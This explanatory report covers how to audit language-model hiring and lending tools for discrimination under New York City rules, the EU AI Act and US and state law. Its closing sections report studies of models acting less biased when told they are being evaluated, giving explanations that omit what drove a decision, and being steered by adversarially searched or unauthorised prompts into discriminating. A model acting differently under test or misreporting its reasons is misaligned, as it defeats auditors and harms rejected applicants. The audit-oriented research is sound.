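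Pooling could cause the same problem with language models, and perhaps a worse one. Employers may give the same model different job descriptions, instructions and company details, any of which can change the gap between groups. An employer whose prompt produces a large gap could contribute data on 200 applicants to a pool of 20,000 and publish a ratio that mostly reflects the results of other companies' prompts.

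The researchers recommend measuring adverse impact for each position and point out that the city's guidance doesn't address the difference. In the department's selection example, a vendor supplies data from several employers, and the auditor calculates one set of ratios from all of it.

Calculating a separate ratio for each position would also prevent false alarms. For example, an employer might select 60% of applicants of every race for position C and 20% for position D. If 80 of 100 White applicants and 20 of 100 Black applicants choose C, and the rest choose D, then 52 White and 28 Black applicants advance. The pooled ratio is 0.54, although the employer selects both groups at the same rate within each position.

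Many positions, however, attract too few applicants for a reliable ratio. Bommasani and colleagues left out any position where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. An auditor could set a similar minimum, report positions that meet it separately, and combine smaller ones only when they involve similar work at the same employer.

Even separate ratios would not show another pattern in the data. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them, more than would be expected if each decision were independent. The researchers found no such excess in the responses to fictitious applications that Kline and colleagues sent to 108 large companies. One likely reason for the difference is that pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so a person whose results suit few of its models may fail repeatedly.

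These applicants were suited to some jobs. When the researchers had 495 of the models assess a random sample of 939 applicants, each person received recommendations from at least 52 models. But to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, an applicant would have to apply for about 25 positions, chosen from those that similar applicants had applied for. If the models' decisions were independent, ten would be enough. An impact ratio can't show this added risk because it compares groups and doesn't include each person's results across employers.

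## What does the EU AI Act require of hiring and credit models?

Unlike New York's law, which prescribes a measure of bias, the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the company choose one. But the Act regulates far more, from a model's training data to its monitoring after release. Most of its rules for hiring and credit models don't apply until 2 December 2027. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them.

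The Act places most duties on the *provider*, the company that develops an AI system and markets it under its own name, and fewer on the *deployer*, the employer or lender that uses the system.

### Which tools count as high-risk?

The rules on bias apply to "high-risk" systems, and *Annex III* lists the uses that usually put a system in this class. These include recruitment, such as targeting job advertisements, filtering applications or evaluating candidates, and assessing people's creditworthiness or giving them credit scores. According to the Act's preamble, such systems can affect people's careers and their access to housing and other essential services, and may perpetuate past discrimination. The credit entry doesn't cover loans to companies or tools for detecting financial fraud.

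Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. A general chatbot isn't high-risk just because someone could screen resumes with it, but an employer that sets one up to rank applicants may become the provider of a high-risk system and take on all of a provider's duties.

Article 6 makes exceptions for systems that don't significantly threaten people's rights. To qualify, a system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions, or prepare for someone else's assessment. No exception applies if the system profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate traits such as their work performance or economic situation. A model that scores resumes almost certainly does this. Software that only converts resumes to a standard format might qualify for an exception. A model that searches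 bank statements for unusual deposits is harder to classify because it prepares for a lending decision but may also evaluate the applicant's finances.

A provider decides for itself whether an exception applies, but if it relies on one, it must document its reasons and register the system. The European Commission had until February 2026 to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. It published a draft on 19 May, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. Under the draft, a tool that materially influences an employment decision can be high-risk even if a person has the final say, as Angene (2026) explains in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. The Commission also gives the example of a firm that uses AI to screen CVs or produce shortlists for apprenticeships, and concludes that no exception applies.

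### What must the provider test?

Providers must identify and reduce foreseeable risks to people's fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. They must also test the system before release against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes this risk management in *High-risk AI systems* as a continuous process that needs regular review throughout the system's life.

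Article 10 requires a provider to examine its training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people the provider intends the system to be used on.

The Act's data rules don't directly require a vendor to test its model's decisions. Suppose a vendor tests its model on 1,000 resumes, half from Black applicants and half from White applicants, with the same range of qualifications in each group. The data would look balanced, but the model could still give the Black applicants lower scores. The vendor would find this only by comparing the two groups' scores.

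Examining the training data is also difficult for a vendor that builds its tool on another company's language model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues studied this situation with developers and compliance staff at a bank. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), they turn the Act's duties into a checklist for recruitment tools. They point out that the vendor is responsible for the whole tool but depends on the model's developer for much of the technical information it needs to show compliance. Article 10 applies only to the test data if developing the system doesn't involve training a model, but it is unclear whether this covers a vendor that uses a finished model without further training.

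The Act requires the vendor and its supplier to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will provide. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine.

The Act's rules on accuracy deal more directly with the model's decisions. A system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently, and the provider must state its accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, the instructions must also report how well the system performs for specific groups.

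None of these provisions specifies whether to use a callback gap, an impact ratio or another measure. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes two questions that earlier researchers raised about the Act: which biases in data make a model discriminatory, and how much evidence a provider needs to show that it has tried hard enough to find and correct them. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes ways to verify compliance, using an audit manual from ISACA, an association of IT auditors. For algorithms, it tells the assessor to check that fairness metrics have been applied across protected groups, which leaves the provider to choose the metric and decide how large a gap is acceptable.

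### Using sensitive data to find bias

A company needs to know real applicants' ethnicity to compare how a model treats ethnic groups among them. EU data protection law gives special protection to data on ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation, and restricts its use. Sex and age do not have this special protection.

The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary. The Omnibus moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models. An employer can now use sensitive data in this way to check a tool it has bought, although the article doesn't require it to. The permission already applies, so companies can look for bias before their other duties begin.

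A company may use sensitive data to correct bias only if it shows that other data, including artificial data, wouldn't be effective. It must also secure the sensitive data, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

An employer that only wants to know whether names affect a model's scores can test it with invented resumes, so it would struggle to justify collecting data on applicants' ethnicity. It has a better case if it wants to find disparities caused by other details, such as addresses or gaps in employment, because a name-swap test can't detect those. The article also forbids other parties from accessing the data, and it is unclear whether that includes an outside auditor working for the company.

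### Duties once the tool is in use

A high-risk system must automatically record events that help to identify risks and monitor its operation. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. An auditor could use these logs to reconstruct what a model decided, but the Act doesn't require them to include applicants' race or sex, and without that information they can't show a gap between groups. Six months is also too short to find out whether most borrowers repay, so a lender that wanted to check its model against repayments would need to keep its records longer.

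The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override it and remain aware of their tendency to trust it too much. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act doesn't require anyone to measure whether these people catch biased recommendations, though participants in the University of Washington experiment often followed them.

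Providers must also collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, and report any "serious incident" they find to the authorities. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), serious incidents include breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights caused by the system, so discrimination by a screening tool could qualify.

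Under *Article 27*, lenders must also assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a system to judge creditworthiness. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm those groups might suffer, who will oversee the system, and what the lender will do if the harm occurs. They must then send the results to the authorities. Most private employers are exempt because, in hiring, the duty covers only public bodies and private companies that provide public services.

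The assessment doesn't have to include a test of the model's decisions. In similar cases, a lender can also rely on an assessment by the provider. The Omnibus also allows the lender to refer to its existing data protection impact assessment or include parts of it.

### Who checks the work?

Under *Article 43*, providers of hiring and credit systems assess their own compliance, without an outside assessor. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* lists the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the requirements, then examines its technical documentation to decide whether the AI system complies. The Act requires no yearly audit, but the provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. A vendor that replaces the language model in its product may therefore need a new assessment, unless the original assessment already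 covered the planned change.

National authorities can inspect the documentation later and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. Bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can also obtain the documentation. If it isn't enough to establish whether someone broke the law, they can ask the authorities to organise a technical test of the system. Someone other than the provider might then test the system's decisions, but only after a regulator had reason to investigate.

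The duties reach different kinds of evidence:

| Duty | Evidence it reaches |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Task outputs, tested with metrics the provider chooses |
| Examining data for bias | The data sets, which are none of the four channels |
| Accuracy | Task outputs |
| Logging and monitoring | Task outputs in real use |
| Human oversight | Task outputs, and stated reasons if the overseer sees them |
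| Lender's impact assessment | A written account of risks, with no test results required |

The Act doesn't expressly require anyone to ask the model about its principles or examine its internal representations, so providers don't have to run the steering tests that Tripathy and Buckmann suggest.

A provider can't meet its duties with documents about principles alone, because the technical documentation must include signed and dated test reports and the metrics used to measure accuracy and potentially discriminatory effects. A developer's published principles, such as Claude's constitution, might help explain how it tried to reduce bias, but they can't replace the test results. The lender's impact assessment comes closest to a duty that a company could fulfil through paperwork alone.

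A provider could still choose a weak test. It might swap the names on 200 resumes, use a one-line prompt, find no significant gap and record that as its evidence. An audit of that size would probably have missed GPT-3.5-turbo's bias, and most of the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found did not appear with simple prompts. A regulator could call the test inadequate, but the Act sets no minimum number of applications and no maximum gap.

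### Delays and missing standards

Technical standards could make these duties more specific. The Commission has asked European standards bodies to write them, and the planned standards include one on managing bias. A provider that follows an officially published standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers.

The standards are late, and the Omnibus gives this as one of the main reasons for postponing the rules. The standards bodies' work is also hard for outsiders to follow. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about how the standards are developed. Even a finished standard might only describe how to choose a fairness metric, without specifying which one to use.

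Some tools may escape the duties even after December 2027. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling it to new customers. A vendor could release a screening tool in November 2027 and avoid the rules for as long as it didn't change the design significantly. This might discourage it from switching to a newer and possibly less biased language model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. EU laws against discrimination already apply to employers and lenders, however old their software is.

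### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the Act also gives people seriously harmed by a high-risk system's output the right to ask the deployer for a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues on behalf of European consumer groups that the explanation must be good enough for people to challenge the decision. The Omnibus didn't postpone this article, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027. It is therefore doubtful that an applicant could use the right before then.

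An article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, suggests that the right in Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already contains a similar one. The GDPR right mainly concerns decisions made without meaningful human involvement, whereas Article 86 also covers decisions a person makes using a model's output.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the GDPR broadly in two cases about credit scores. In the first, decided in December 2023, a lender had refused a loan because of a low score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA wouldn't disclose how it weighted the applicant's information, and argued that it only supplied scores while lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR generally prohibits such decisions unless a law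 permits them, the person has explicitly consented or a contract makes them necessary. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor whose resume scores largely determine whom employers interview.

In the second case, from February 2025, an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If Dun & Bradstreet considered some of the information a trade secret, it had to give that information to a court or data protection authority, which would decide how much the customer could see.

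A language model's own account of a decision may not meet this standard, because it can leave out something that influenced the result. The court suggested telling people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. For example, a lender could rerun a refused application with a higher income and report whether the model approved it. This explanation would rely on the model's decisions instead of its stated reasons. The lender would need to run each version several times, because a model's answer can vary between runs.

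## What do US federal and state laws require?

US federal law makes employers and lenders liable for discrimination, but it doesn't require a bias audit for hiring models, as New York City does, or testing before release, as the EU does. An audit is therefore useful mainly for finding a violation early or as evidence in a lawsuit.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against any individual "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate on those grounds and several others, including age and marital status, in "any aspect of a credit transaction". That includes interest rates, so an audit that counts only approvals misses part of what the law covers.

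Neither act exempts decisions made by software. An employer can't defend skewed scores by citing the model's stated principle that race shouldn't matter. At most, that principle might help show that the employer meant well when choosing the model.

Good intentions are no defence against a claim of disparate impact. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a company that required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Court ruled against the company.

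Congress wrote disparate-impact claims into Title VII in 1991. An applicant must show that a particular practice, such as marking down applicants for gaps in employment, causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective practice that does less harm.

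### The federal retreat from disparate impact

An April 2025 executive order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then dropped the disparate-impact theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

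The Justice Department went further on 9 June 2026 with the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the memo that declared the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule unlawful. The memo argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid it, so disparate-impact liability should cover only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

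Under the memo's reading, an employer would only need to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and selection procedures such as aptitude tests would get the benefit of the doubt. A screening model might still fail this standard if, like Laya, it identified suitable candidates barely more often than chance.

Applicants would also have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity. A low impact ratio among real applicants can't prove this, but an auditor could change one detail of the applications at a time and see how the scores change. Finally, applicants would need specific evidence of an equally effective alternative. An auditor could look for one by running a second model or prompt on the same applications and comparing its accuracy and impact ratios with those of the original.

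The memo binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains. Applicants can still sue employers for disparate impact, but they can expect little help from the federal government.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) made the federal change in lending through a formal rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which it published on 22 April and which took effect on 21 July. Since 1977, the regulation had included a statement that Congress intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, to apply to credit. The CFPB replaced it with a statement that the Act provides no such test.

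The CFPB bases this on the Act's wording. Some other discrimination laws prohibit actions that "otherwise adversely affect" people, a phrase about results that ECOA lacks. Opponents replied that a 1976 Senate report expressly said courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The Supreme Court has never decided the question, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may not accept the CFPB's answer.

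Coots and colleagues studied an online lender that used a model with no information about sex but charged women more than their repayment records justified. Under the CFPB's reading, that wouldn't violate ECOA unless the lender had intended it. Home loans are different because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. A lender that used one model for mortgages and car loans could therefore face a claim over the model's effects on the mortgages but not on the car loans.

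The new rule still prohibits a neutral criterion that serves as a proxy for a protected trait if the lender designed or applied it to help or harm a group. To find out whether the lender did so, an auditor would have to read its prompts, emails and design documents as well as test the model.

### Unequal treatment in either direction

Disparate treatment remains illegal under both acts. The Office of Legal Counsel itself reads "because of" as requiring that the protected trait made a difference to the decision. A name-swap test is well suited to finding such a difference because it changes only the name and checks whether the model's decisions systematically change.

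Courts usually also require proof of intent, and it is unsettled whose intent counts when a model makes the decision. An employer could argue that it didn't know about the bias and had told the model not to discriminate. A rejected applicant could reply that the employer adopted the model's decision as its own, and that, under a 1977 Supreme Court decision, courts can sometimes infer a discriminatory motive from a difference in treatment alone. The employer's argument would be much weaker if it had kept using the model after an audit revealed the bias, which gives a cautious employer a reason not to audit.

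A model that favours minority applicants can also violate Title VII, which protects "any individual". In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that members of a majority group don't need stronger evidence than anyone else. If Claude 4 Sonnet selects Tamika Williams for an interview but rejects Todd Baker, who has the same resume, because of race or sex, Baker may have a claim. Most of the newer models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* tended to favour minority applicants, so an auditor should test for gaps in both directions.

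The ban on disparate treatment also limits how an employer can correct a gap. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates did better than others. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. Title VII also forbids employers to adjust test scores or set different cutoffs by race or sex, so an employer whose model produces an impact ratio of 0.70 for Black applicants can't add points to their scores.

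The memo takes a stricter view, treating even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if the employer's purpose is to alter the racial balance. By that reasoning, an employer that dropped an unnecessary requirement in order to raise a group's selection rate would be taking a legal risk. Removing names from resumes is easier to defend because it makes the treatment of applicants more equal, regardless of its effect on selection rates.

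### Reasons for refusing credit

ECOA entitles people refused credit to a statement of the specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, lenders must give the principal reasons and can't say only that the applicant fell short of an internal standard or a qualifying score. The CFPB's official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

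A lender that copied a language model's explanation into the letter could easily break this rule, because these explanations often omit factors that influenced the model's decision. If the letter cited the applicant's debts but the refusal had another cause, the reason would sound specific, but the applicant might pay off the debts and be refused again.

The commentary describes ways to find the principal reasons on a traditional scorecard, which awards separate points for income, debts and so on. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who just passed. A language model awards no separate points, so the lender would have to change the application and observe the decision. Imagine that it sets each factor to the typical value for approved applicants and submits every version 100 times:

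| Change to the refused application | Approvals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Lower debt payments | 9 |
| Longer credit history | 12 |
| No recent missed payment | 71 |

The missed payment is the main reason, whatever the model wrote. The method can mislead when factors work together, since a model might approve the loan only if both the debts and the credit history improved, so the lender should also test some combinations. It should also swap the applicant's name, because a letter that lists only financial reasons would be false if the applicant's race had changed the decision.

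### Workday and Eightfold

The best-known American lawsuit over hiring software is against a vendor, not an employer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023, alleging that companies using its screening tools had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Workday replied that it only supplied software to the companies that did the hiring.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case against Workday go ahead on the theory that the company acted as the employers' agent when it screened applicants for them. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* quotes her warning that treating software differently from human decision-makers would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

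She dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but kept his disparate impact claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The federal government has turned against disparate impact, the theory that allowed the case to proceed. Mobley's evidence was weak by an auditor's standards. He pointed to the number of rejections, to emails that arrived outside business hours or within an hour of his application, and to allegedly biased training data. That was enough to make the claim plausible, but nobody has yet proved that the tools discriminate.

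In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants over 40 to join the age claim against Workday. The group could be very large, because employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications using Workday's tools in the relevant period, according to court filings cited in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026).

Workday denies the allegations and says its technology uses only qualifications, not traits such as race or age. Even if that is true, a tool can have a disparate impact without using protected traits. On 22 June 2026, Lin refused to dismiss a claim that the software screens out disabled applicants by relying on signs of illness, such as medical leave. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives gaps in employment as another example. Lin also ruled that California's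 discrimination law can apply to applicants elsewhere, because Workday allegedly runs its screening from its headquarters there. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that on 6 July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her decision that federal age discrimination law allows job applicants to sue over disparate impact.

A magistrate judge's ruling on 29 May could matter more to auditors. The judge held that Workday didn't have to hand over the results of its own bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday also didn't have to produce its customers' applicant data, which belong to the customers under its contracts, according to CDF Labor Law (2026). Applicants who want to calculate impact ratios may have to seek the data from each employer. Workday can tell the public that it tests its products rigorously without showing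 anyone the results, but it would probably have to disclose them if it wanted to use them in its defence.

ECOA gives lenders a similar protection. It can keep a voluntary "self-test" confidential if the lender corrects any likely violations it finds. The test must produce information that the lender couldn't get from its loan files, so a name-swap test probably qualifies, but an analysis of past approvals doesn't.

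*Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in a California court in January 2026, is based on consumer reporting law and doesn't depend on proving bias. Eightfold is the vendor whose staff carried out one of the resume audits described earlier. The suit alleges that Eightfold gathers information about applicants from sources such as social media and scores how well they are likely to do (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*). The plaintiffs argue that this makes Eightfold a consumer reporting agency, like the companies that compile credit reports, under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law.

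If the court agrees, applicants would gain the right to know about their profiles and dispute mistakes in them. An auditor would then have to check whether the information behind each score was accurate. An even-handed model could still fail, for example by scoring someone on the social media profile of another person with the same name.

### What the states add

Many states have their own discrimination laws, which the federal changes leave in place. In September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states issued joint guidance stating that disparate impact liability remains lawful and enforceable under federal and state law.

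Colorado has the most detailed new rules. Its law on automated decisions, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's attorney general adopted rules for it on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the main ones. The rules presume that a tool's score, ranking, classification or recommendation about a person materially influenced the decision if the employer saw it before or while deciding. New York City takes nearly the opposite approach, defining the tools it covers narrowly.

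A Colorado employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the person who made the decision reviewed substantial other information and had the time, expertise and authority to reach an independent view. Evidence that the employer made a decision that went against the tool also counts. In one of the rules' examples, a manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their scores. The employer can probably rebut the presumption in that case, but not if the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list.

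An auditor would therefore need records of what reviewers read, how long they took and how often they disagreed with the model. But the presumption determines only whether the law covers a tool, not whether anyone discriminated. A reviewer could often disagree with the model without changing its racial gap.

Employers must also tell rejected candidates within 30 days what role the tool played. A candidate who asks for a human review must get one within 45 days, and the reviewer may not use AI. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and employers have 60 days to correct a violation. A court has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

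California regulators have clarified that existing discrimination law applies fully to automated hiring tools and that employers remain responsible for the decisions, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026). Under regulations in force since October 2025, a court can consider an employer's bias testing as evidence, including how good, recent and broad the tests were and what the employer did about the results. This gives employers a reason to test that federal law largely does not, and it means that swapping names on 200 resumes with a one-line prompt would be a poor defence. Employers must also keep the records for four years, while the EU's minimum for logs is six months.

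Illinois amended its Human Rights Act, effective January 2026. Employers may not use AI in recruitment, hiring or promotion if it has the effect of discriminating by a protected trait, and they must give notice when they use it for such decisions. The Act's text therefore includes an effects test, which the CFPB found missing in ECOA. It also bans using zip codes as a proxy for protected traits. An auditor could test for this by changing only the address on a resume, much as Bowen and colleagues changed only the city on mortgage applications.

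States can act against lenders without a special AI law, as Massachusetts did in July 2025, when its attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender. The state alleged that Earnest's model for refinancing loans used the average default rate at the applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. It also alleged that Earnest automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status and gave applicants inadequate notices of why it had refused them. The settlement required Earnest to test its models and set up a system for overseeing them.

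A name-swap test would have missed the college variable, because both applications in each pair would list the same college. The attorney general's case instead depended on examining what went into the model and how its decisions affected different groups.

| Law | What an auditor would need to examine |
|---|---|
| Title VII | Decisions on matched applications; selection rates by group and evidence that the tool predicts job performance |
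| ECOA | Approvals and prices on matched applications; signs of deliberate proxies; whether the reasons given for a refusal are the real ones |
| Fair Housing Act | Mortgage approvals and prices by group |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act, if it covers hiring scores | The accuracy of applicants' profiles and their chance to correct them |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | What reviewers saw, how long they had and whether they departed from the score |
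| California regulations | Decisions by group; the quality of past bias tests and the employer's response |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | Decisions by group; the effect of zip codes |
| Massachusetts settlement | The model's input variables; loan decisions by group; refusal notices |

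## Which evidence should an audit rely on when the two disagree?

If a model's stated principle is that race should not matter but its decisions favour one race, an auditor should rely on the decisions. Three main arguments support this, and each has limits.

The most direct reason to rely on a model's decisions is that they affect people. An applicant rejected because of a name loses the interview, whatever the model says about fairness. But an output affects people only through what the employer does with it. In Zhao and colleagues' simulated hiring committees, candidates from top-tier universities scored higher than otherwise identical candidates from third-tier ones, yet hiring rates differed by only one or two percentage points. A more selective employer might have turned the same scores into a larger gap. The auditor should therefore test the output the employer uses, with the employer's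 own cutoff. The same score can also mean different things in different models. Roy and colleagues found that the score that best separated a model's acceptances from its rejections ranged from 53 to 73 across four models.

Liability under discrimination law also depends more on a model's decisions than on its stated principles. New York City's audits use only selection or scoring rates, and an employer can't defend skewed decisions by citing a model's principles. However, American law requires lenders to give accurate reasons for refusing credit, and it sometimes requires proof of intent. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that testing a model can't reveal what its developers intended.

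The third argument is that developers can easily train a model to sound fair. GPT-3.5 described African Americans more favourably than GPT-3 did, but judged writers of African American English about as harshly. However, developers can also train a model to make different decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann made Gemma-3 discriminate against mortgage applicants with Black-associated names by training 5,888 of its 12 billion parameters, for less than a dollar. A developer could presumably also train a model to pass a familiar test. Casper, Ezell and colleagues warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that developers who know the test cases can fix the model's answers to them and leave the underlying flaw. Decisions are the better evidence only if the auditor uses cases the developer hasn't seen.

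### What can a test of decisions miss?

A test covers only the cases the auditor tries. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, for example, racial bias depended strongly on how the job posting was worded.

The format of a question can also affect a model's score on a fairness test. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models questions from two fairness tests in 22 formats, which differed only in how the answer options looked and whether the model answered before or after explaining itself. On a scale from −1 to 1, GLM 4.7 Flash's score for disability bias was 0.079 in one format and −0.005 in another. Format typically accounted for between 55% and 90% of the variation in a model's scores, depending on the measure, but the only other source of variation was randomness between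 runs, so the scores may not have moved far. The study also used test questions rather than hiring decisions.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how models' own values influence their answers, found that adding a line saying the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the measured bias in almost all the models tested. This makes it hard to defend Cen and Alur's earlier claim that an AI system, unlike a human recruiter who can hide preferences from an auditor, is guaranteed to behave in practice as it did in tests. However, the task in that study wasn't about hiring, and Hsu and Arnesen found no significant effect when they told agents only that they were being evaluated.

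Auditors can't yet reliably measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that a prompt that detects this recognition well in one model may do little better than chance in another. Submitting one application at a time probably makes recognition less likely, because the model can't compare names. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to describe the purpose of such requests, none called them a fairness test, but Gemini 3.1 Pro picked that answer from a list 96% of the time. Records of real decisions avoid the problem because they don't involve a test.

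A model's decisions may stop being fair when its prompt changes. Tripathy and Buckmann had another language model search for instructions that would make Gemma-3 reject more mortgage applicants with Black-sounding names without openly asking it to discriminate. They ran the search four times and tested each resulting instruction on 500 new pairs of applications.

| What the instruction told Gemma-3 to favour | White names approved | Black names approved |
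|---|---|---|
| "Social credibility", judged partly by name and region | 37.6% | 10.0% |
| A name and location typical of the area's successful homeowners | 24.4% | 2.8% |
| "Professional pedigree" | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| Applicants who fit the usual mould of a dependable borrower | 19.6% | 17.8% |

The two largest gaps came from instructions to consider the applicant's name, which a lender trying to be fair wouldn't write. The third is more worrying, because a lender might use similar language without thinking about race. But the search targeted harmful instructions, so it doesn't show how often ordinary ones have this effect.

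### What do the other channels add?

A model's stated principles can help an auditor choose what to test. If one principle is that standard English should count for customer-facing jobs, the auditor can check whether the model penalises dialect in those jobs and in others. If the principle is that employers should help under-represented groups, the auditor can look for a gap in their favour. The stated principles also affect the remedy. A model that is following a principle the employer rejects may need different instructions, while one whose stated principles already include equal treatment probably needs more than a reminder. The developer's own records are better evidence of the developer's aims than the model's account is. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have access to these records, including those on training methods and internal test results.

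An auditor can check a stated reason by changing the cited factor and seeing whether the decision changes. The same method can reveal a double standard. Claude 4 Sonnet mentioned the military background of both Tamika Williams and Todd Baker, and removing it from both resumes would show whether it had counted only against Baker.

A model's stated reasons can sometimes expose an improper influence. Roy and colleagues tested whether company insiders or applicants could change a model's decision with unauthorised instructions, such as an order to waive a requirement. The model's justification had a new error or contradiction in all 93 cases where the decision changed as instructed, but in only 8 of the 2,098 cases where it stayed the same. This result is partly unavoidable, since the resume hadn't changed and the model had to misreport or contradict it. Racial bias is harder to detect this way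 because a model can cite different true facts for each applicant, as Claude did with Williams and Baker.

Zhao and colleagues used agents' reasons as an early warning. Agents based on GPT-5.4-mini raised concerns linked to career gaps in 94% of their private assessments of candidates with a gap and 32% for candidates without one, although hiring rates barely differed. Some of the difference in concerns is natural, because only one group had a gap to discuss. But in a later experiment the committees hired about 93% of candidates, so concerns had little chance to affect the result. Concerns might matter more at an employer that interviews one applicant in ten.

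Internal representations are most useful for finding the cause of a known gap. When Karvonen and Marks neutralised the signals for race and sex, the hiring gaps nearly disappeared. These signals might also help predict future bias, but nobody has shown that models with stronger signals are more likely to become biased, and Tripathy and Buckmann leave that question to later research. Until it is answered, a strong racial signal is a reason to test more prompts but doesn't prove discrimination.

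### Which evidence do published frameworks call for?

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least *black-box access*, meaning they can submit any input to the finished model and see the output. Examining the training data or method can't replace this, because the same data or method can produce models that behave differently. They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car without inspecting its parts. Auditors can also reuse the same black-box test when a developer changes how the model works inside.

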